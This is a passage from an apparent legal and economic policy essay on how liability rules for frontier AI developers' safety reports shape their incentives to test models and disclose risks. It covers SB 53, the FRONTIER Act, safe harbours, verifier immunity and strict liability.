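The frontier laws will give claimants more public evidence. Investors filed 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Pao and colleagues. Those investors mostly had to rely on leaks, former employees and whatever companies chose to publish. Large developers must now publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, which investors can compare with a chief executive's remarks without discovery.

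Pao and colleagues give the example of a company whose published report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If its chief executive then tells investors that the system covers everything customers build with those models, the claim clearly goes beyond the report. The report's publication does not prove that he had read it, but he would find it awkward to deny knowing what his own company had told the public.

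Other records go only to the authorities. Developers must send California and New York confidential summaries of their risk assessments and report critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that the public may not be able to see California's incident reports. An attorney general can use these records immediately, while an investor may learn of them only after surviving a motion to dismiss. SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the redacted information for five years, but this requirement doesn't cover test results that were never in the document.

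A dated report can establish that a company had received certain information by a particular day. It is less useful for showing what an individual understood, as the failed claims against Barra demonstrate. A court could infer little about what a director understood from a quarterly summary that mentions "some concerning results", especially if the testers themselves were unsure what the results meant. A summary that described the six answers and the split vote, and listed its recipients, would be much harder to explain away.

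Good records also help honest companies. Pao and colleagues advise developers to document the factual basis for each claim about AI before making it. If the person who wrote "no meaningful risk" had noted that day why the six answers seemed trivial to him, the note would be far more convincing than the same explanation given two years later by someone facing a lawsuit.

### At trial

After discovery, the company can ask the judge to end the case by arguing that no reasonable jury could find the required state of mind. If the judge refuses, a jury decides which witnesses to believe. Under the 1995 law, any defendant in a private securities case can have the jurors answer a written question about that defendant's own state of mind at the time. The jurors have to consider the author of the report, the executive who approved it and anyone else the investors have sued, and cannot simply decide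 that "the company" must have known.

Suppose the author testifies that he agreed with the three reviewers who saw no serious risk. The investors show the jury an email in which he asked a colleague, "Do we have to mention the six?" He says he was asking what the law required. The investors say he knew that readers would care. If the jurors find the two explanations equally likely, the investors lose, because at trial they have to show that theirs is more likely. Two equally likely explanations would have been enough for the investors to survive the motion to dismiss.

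## How broad standards can discourage testing and candour, and how to limit this

Investors could question the author about his email only because the company had run the tests. A developer that never ran them would have no logs to hand over and no reviewers' dissent to explain. Rules about state of mind therefore affect what companies choose to find out, as well as what they say.

A company that is liable only for dangers it knew about can save money by not looking for them. But making it liable for almost any safety statement that turns out to be wrong can give it a financial reason to say nothing. Economists use the term "over-deterrence" when fear of liability discourages useful conduct, such as testing or frank publication.

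### When ignorance is cheaper

The standard analysis of the first problem is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), which considers a party that must decide whether to pay to learn how dangerous its activity is before it chooses its precautions. Under strict liability, the party pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has good reason to find out. Under negligence, its incentive to investigate depends largely on how the court treats a party that never did. Ignorance is an excuse if the court considers only what the party actually knew, but not if the court also asks what a careful party would have learned.

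Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost $30 million and avoid $100 million of expected harm. Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million. With it, the expected cost is $5 million, of which $2 million is for the test and $3 million is the expected cost of the fix. Testing therefore saves society an expected $5 million, but whether the company tests depends on who pays for the harm.

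| Liability rule | Company's expected cost if it does not test | Company's expected cost if it tests | Its cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays only for flaws it knew about | $0 | $5 million | Not testing |
| It pays for unknown flaws too | $10 million | $5 million | Testing |
| It pays for unknown flaws too, but has only $40 million | $4 million | $5 million | Not testing |

Wilful blindness does not solve the problem in the first row, because a company that puts the chance of a flaw at 10 percent does not believe that one probably exists. Under a recklessness standard, a manager who had seen these figures and skipped the test anyway might be liable, since he would have known of a serious risk, but a manager who had never worked out the figures would not be.

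### When looking for wrongdoing is expensive

Companies also have to decide how hard to look for misconduct by their staff, such as an employee altering a test summary. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, explains why making a company pay for all its employees' crimes can discourage it from looking. Monitoring prevents some crimes, but it also uncovers others for which the company must pay.

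Suppose a company's employees would commit ten frauds a year, each causing $500,000 of harm. The authorities would discover one, and the fine for each fraud discovered is $5 million. A monitoring programme would prevent four of the frauds but lead the authorities to three of the remaining six. The company's fines would rise from $5 million to $15 million, even though the programme would reduce the harm from $5 million to $3 million.

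*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends high penalties, with a large discount for companies that monitor their staff, investigate and report what they find. A company that had done everything required would still pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the example, the authorities discover half of the remaining frauds, so the reduced fine would be $1 million for each fraud they discover. The company would pay $3 million in total, which equals the harm from all six remaining frauds and is less than it would pay without monitoring.

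The fine that remains after the discount gives the company a reason to limit risky activities that monitoring cannot make safe. It is hard for a prosecutor to decide who has earned the discount, because this requires distinguishing a developer that really checks its test summaries from one that has only bought a training video about honesty.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a voluntary safety report. The report would be worth $1 million to it in customers' trust, but there is a 2 percent chance that someone will show that a statement in it was misleading. If that would cost the company $100 million, the expected loss is $2 million, which is more than the report is worth, so the company has a financial reason not to publish. The expected loss falls to $20,000 if the only consequence would be a $1 million penalty, and publishing is then worthwhile.

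The smaller figure is the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. The larger one is closer to the cost of a shareholder lawsuit, which the same report could also provoke. A company's lawyers will add up all the possible consequences of a sentence in the report, so a modest penalty in one statute does little to reassure them if other laws remain harsh.

Requiring companies to publish what they know can also discourage them from testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. In the model, when disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding bad results or never tested.

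For example, suppose a product causes either $2 or $10 of expected harm, with equal probability, and half of all companies have tested theirs. If disclosure is voluntary, the silent companies are the half that haven't tested, whose products cause $6 of harm on average, and the quarter that tested and found $10. Buyers therefore expect $7.33 of harm from a silent company. A company that tests can disclose a $2 result, which lowers buyers' estimate to $2, or stay silent about a $10 result and lose only the cost of the test.

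If disclosure is mandatory and companies obey, silence means a company has not tested, so buyers expect $6 of harm. A test is then as likely to raise their estimate by $4 as to lower it by $4. The company can still gain something by adjusting its price, but testing is less attractive.

In general terms, let h be the harm, f(h) its probability density, π(h) the company's profit when buyers expect harm h, and s the harm that buyers expect from a silent company. The value of a test to the company is:

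- E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) if disclosure is mandatory
- ∫₀ˢ [π(h) − π(s)] f(h) dh if disclosure is voluntary

The second value is always larger, so more companies test under voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either system can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers all the information companies have, but companies have less information because fewer of them test.

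The model fits frontier AI imperfectly. It deals with harm to customers, who will pay less for a dangerous product, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly not be customers. Someone who uses an AI system to draft letters may not pay much more for one that refuses to help with weapons, so the company has less commercial reason to test voluntarily. The model also leaves out the possibility of making the product safer after a bad test result, which is one of the main reasons to test an AI system.

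### Does SB 53 encourage silence?

Some critics of SB 53 argue that it discourages candour. They say a developer's safest course is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers even interviews and blog posts, and the developer cannot be sure how a court will later read a remark. The pressure to stay silent may be greatest when the developer's view is unusual, because a court might find it harder to accept as reasonable.

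Defenders of the law reply that large developers cannot avoid the subject, because they must cover it in the frameworks and reports they have to publish. Critics accept that this limits the damage but point out that nobody has to discuss the subject in podcasts and blog posts. An engineer's informal account of her worries may tell the public more than a report edited by lawyers.

Both sides have a point, but the penalty alone probably has little effect on a large developer. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to silence its chief executive over a small chance of a $1 million penalty, especially when the law excuses honest and reasonable statements. Possible lawsuits and damage to its reputation give it stronger reasons to be careful. The ban also discourages baseless reassurance, and the public loses nothing if a company stops calling untested models safe.

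The ban in the *FRONTIER Act*, the bill in Congress, covers only knowing falsehoods in reports that developers have to publish anyway, so it gives them little reason to keep quiet elsewhere. Without that limit, the bill could be a greater threat, because its daily penalties could add up to the $100 million that made silence the better choice in the example.

### How jurors treat companies that analysed a risk

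The best-known evidence that liability discourages companies from studying risks comes from two experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, which he summarises in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015). In the first, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million per life. The company had kept the old design, people had died, and courts had awarded their families $800,000 in compensation. Each participant decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

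Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. The last two rows of the table come from the second experiment, which had 206 participants.

| What the company did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis, because it thought any risk was insignificant | 85 percent | $1 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
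| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $3 million, as the federal regulator then did | No fewer | $10 million |
| Ignored an analysis by one of its engineers | 89 percent | $3 million |
| Used an analysis and explained that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76 percent | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's own method received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated its $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. The psychologist Robert MacCoun was not surprised by the hostility to such analyses. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he recalls the outcry when people learned that Ford had decided against an $11 safety change to the Pinto after comparing costs and benefits.

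These results are weaker evidence against testing than they seem. In every version, the company left the danger in place, so the experiments do not show how jurors would treat a company that found a problem and fixed it. The first company thought any risk was insignificant, while those that used an analysis had estimated the deaths and decided that preventing them cost too much. Participants may have been punishing that decision rather than the analysis. They also answered individually, without deliberating as a real jury would.

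In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), law professor Neal Feigenson reviews a book that includes this research. He notes that ExxonMobil partly sponsored the work but does not dismiss it for that reason. He accepts that jurors departed from the standards the researchers had set for them, but objects that the researchers slanted their interpretation against juries and ignored retribution, one of the purposes of punitive damages. A juror who wants to punish a company for knowingly accepting deaths may not care whether the award produces the most efficient level of safety.

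### What companies have done

Viscusi also blames real verdicts for the poor safety culture behind GM's faulty ignition switch. In 1999 a California jury ordered GM to pay $4.9 billion, later reduced, over a fuel-tank fire. The claimants had used an internal memo that put the benefit of preventing such fires at no more than $2.40 a car and the cost of moving the tank at $8.59. In 2014 GM commissioned a 315-page investigation of the ignition switch, and the investigators reported no economic analyses of safety. GM had also told its staff to avoid words such as "defect".

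Fear of juries could explain this, but so could ordinary reluctance to hear bad news. The 1999 case is also a poor example of a jury punishing good analysis. In its memo, GM valued a life at about $200,000. Using the $7 million figure that economists then favoured, Viscusi calculates a benefit of $77 a car, so moving the tank would have been well worth the money.

Meta is a more recent example. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on how its products affected teenagers. Other current and former employees later told Congress that Meta had tightened its rules on sensitive research about six weeks after the leak. They said it suggested that researchers either involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their findings, or write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Meta called this account false and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social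 issues by its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

If the employees are right, Meta restricted its own knowledge because some of what it knew had leaked. It is unclear how much of the change was due to fear of liability, since the leak had also embarrassed Meta and led to hearings in Congress. Meta's figure shows that research continued, but not which questions its researchers avoided.

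Studies of other industries have reached different conclusions about whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose less. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) examined 827 shareholder lawsuits over disclosures and found that the companies generally disclosed less afterwards. But Houston and colleagues (2019) found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when legal changes made lawsuits less likely, and more when legal changes made lawsuits more likely. One explanation for the second finding is that companies warn investors early to avoid being accused of hiding bad news.

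In medicine, candour may even reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. They could not show that the programme caused these declines, because claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

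Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers would benefit from openness too. They cite research on nuclear security, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability. They also argue that strict documentation rules for aviation software have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. But these are analogies, and AI developers lack the decades of accident records and agreed testing methods that nuclear operators and aircraft makers have.

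There is very little direct evidence about AI developers. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and there seems to be no published study of whether it has led developers to test or disclose less. OpenAI's promise in September to report problems of uncertain significance suggests that the law has not stopped disclosure in the industry, but one company's policy, adopted after a public scandal, is weak evidence about the others.

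### Duties to test

Requiring companies to test is the most direct way to stop them from benefiting from ignorance. If the penalty for skipping the $2 million test exceeded $5 million, the company in the first example would run the test even if it were liable only for known flaws.

Negligence law already imposes a weak version of this duty. Kierans and colleagues mention a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although most tugboats had none. The court reasoned that a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, a developer might be negligent for skipping an inexpensive safety test that none of its competitors run. But a negligence claim usually comes after someone has been hurt.

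The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow. Without such a minimum, a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising fewer tests.

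The main objection to requiring tests is that regulators may not know which tests matter. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. A rule written for last year's AI models could be just as incomplete. In the invented case, the company could satisfy a duty to run 200 trials by using only obvious wording. A duty to look for the most effective wording would be more useful but harder to enforce.

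### Protection for companies that analyse, report and correct

Another approach is to make the results less dangerous to the company. Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that analyse risks using the federal government's methods and the value it places on a life, which was $9.1 million for transport when he wrote. If the analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could use the analysis as a defence, but claimants could not introduce it as evidence. A company that rejected a worthwhile feature would get no protection.

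This would encourage companies to study risks, but it is one-sided because the company would decide whether the jury saw the analysis. It would also be hard to apply to AI. Transport regulators can estimate risks from long records of crashes, but nobody knows the probability that six dangerous answers will lead to an attack. A developer could choose an optimistic estimate and keep the analysis behind it out of court.

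A statute could encourage prompt correction by excusing an honest mistake that the company corrected within, say, ten days of discovering it. Suppose a developer reports "no meaningful risk" and learns a month later that simple rewording of requests produces dangerous answers in 30 percent of trials. Its lawyers may worry that a correction will look like an admission that the first report was dishonest. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect, but it is uncertain whether a corrected report would count as one.

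A company could abuse a protection for corrected statements by publishing a reassuring statement at launch and correcting it after most customers had signed. The protection should therefore cover only companies that believed their original statement. It might still encourage carelessness, so a legislature could also require the statement to have been reasonable, or reduce the penalty instead of cancelling it.

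By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states gave companies a legal privilege to keep their internal environmental audits secret, and some excused violations that a company had found, disclosed and corrected. Arlen and Kraakman judged that the audit privileges did not give companies enough incentive to monitor, investigate and report. A privilege removes one reason not to conduct an audit, but does not by itself give the company a reason to report what it finds.

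### Confidential reporting

Confidential reporting lets a company warn the authorities about a risk without alerting everyone who might sue. American aviation has used such a system since the 1970s. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

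Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, developers would report critical safety incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, which could show the reports only to staff who needed them. The department would give Congress anonymised totals each year. But state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and those who did could sue developers for violating the bill's reporting rules. Unlike pilots who report to NASA, developers would therefore be reporting to officials who could sue them.

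Giving developers more protection would probably produce franker reports, but it would leave the public less able to judge the risk. For example, a hospital deciding whether to buy a model could not use an incident report it was not allowed to read. One compromise would be to keep technical details and employees' names confidential while publishing a short account of what happened.

### Good-faith exceptions and penalties that rise with fault

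A good-faith exception, which protects honest and reasonable statements, makes it safer to publish. If it cut the chance of losing $100 million from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected loss would fall from $2 million to $500,000. The developer in the second example would then publish its report.

The exceptions in the frontier laws will not lead to franker reports on their own, because a developer they protect may still face a consumer-protection case over the same statement. A legislature that wanted franker reports could extend the exceptions to other claims over the same document, but customers who had relied on an honest mistake would then bear their own losses.

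An exception that required only honesty would reward ignorance, because an author who has seen no test results can sincerely believe almost anything. Also requiring the statement to be reasonable reduces this problem. A company could still avoid the requirement by not testing and saying nothing, so the exception works best alongside duties to test and publish.

Penalties can also depend on the company's state of mind. A company might owe compensation for any misleading statement, a moderate penalty if it had been careless, and a much larger one if it had lied. This would reduce the risk for honest speakers while making the penalty for lying too large to treat as an ordinary business expense.

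However, a large extra penalty for knowledge can discourage testing. Suppose the company in the first example pays for all harm, and owes another $200 million if it knew of a flaw and left it in place. If fixing the flaw costs $30 million, the extra penalty makes no difference, because the company will fix any flaw it finds. If fixing it costs $120 million, the expected cost is $14 million with testing and $10 million without, so the company has a financial reason not to test. A test would still be useful, because users could protect themselves if the company warned them.

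This problem is smaller if the extra penalty is for hiding the flaw rather than for knowing about it. The company could then test and publish a warning without owing the extra $200 million. It would still have to pay for the harm, as it would have without the test.

### Immunity for verifiers

Liability can also discourage outside verifiers from taking work. If a verifier earned $5 million for assessing a developer's safeguards but faced a 0.1 percent chance of owing $10 billion after a catastrophe, its expected loss would be $10 million. That is twice its fee, so it should refuse the work.

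The U.S. House of Representatives bill would therefore make licensed verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by the catastrophic risks of models they had assessed. The only exception is for claims for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The definition of that term comes from a law protecting makers of emergency medicines and vaccines. Broadly, a claimant would have to show that the verifier acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

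Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. A verifier that followed the bill's requirements and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A company whose factory was destroyed could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied, because the exception does not cover damage to property.

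This protection seems broader than necessary. A verifier that barely looked at a model would be safer from lawsuits than one that looked closely and misreported what it found. The government could revoke a careless verifier's licence, and would have to in some cases where a model the verifier approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, but revocation would not compensate anyone harmed. The bill could instead cap a careless verifier's liability at an amount it could insure, and remove the cap if the verifier had been reckless.

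### Shielding developers

Illinois SB 3444, which is separate from the enacted SB 315, would extend a similar idea to developers. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for very large harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published the required safety reports. The publication requirement would give developers a reason to disclose risks, and the shield could make them more candid, because an honest description of a risk would be less likely to lead to a ruinous lawsuit.

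The shield would leave the victims of a careless developer without compensation. It would also weaken the incentive to test. A developer that had never suspected a danger would have a good defence to a charge of recklessness, whereas one that had found the danger and released the model anyway would not. In the first example, the company would again lose nothing by not testing. A duty to test could correct this, but only if the tests were good enough to find dangers the developer had not thought of.

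### Strict liability for harm

Strict liability, by contrast, gives a developer no advantage from staying ignorant of risks. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues for this approach in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). He objects that the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have held developers liable only for failing to take specified precautions. Since nobody yet knows how to make frontier models safe, he argues, developers should have a reason to invent better precautions as well as take the listed ones.

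Weil compares frontier AI to blasting and hazardous waste disposal, for which American courts already impose strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes the same comparison in a model bill. The bill would apply when a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, a burden the institute considers impossible when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

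Weil thinks the strongest objection to strict liability is that it would inhibit innovation. He replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. That reply assumes that developers are paid for most of the good. If a model helps scientists find a cure, most of the benefit goes to patients. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit might abandon a model that would benefit society overall.

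Another objection is that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. The last row of the first table shows this problem, where a company with only $40 million skips a worthwhile test. Weil proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and large punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes. However, insurers might refuse to cover the largest risks. Near misses are also useful only if someone reveals them, and punitive damages would give developers a strong reason to keep them secret.

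The Future of Life Institute bill would apply only after catastrophic harm, so it would not help customers or investors who relied on a false report before anyone was hurt. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries, and the best evidence might be the developer's own logs. A strictly liable developer has a strong reason to find and fix dangers, but it may also have a reason not to keep records that could connect its model to a disaster.
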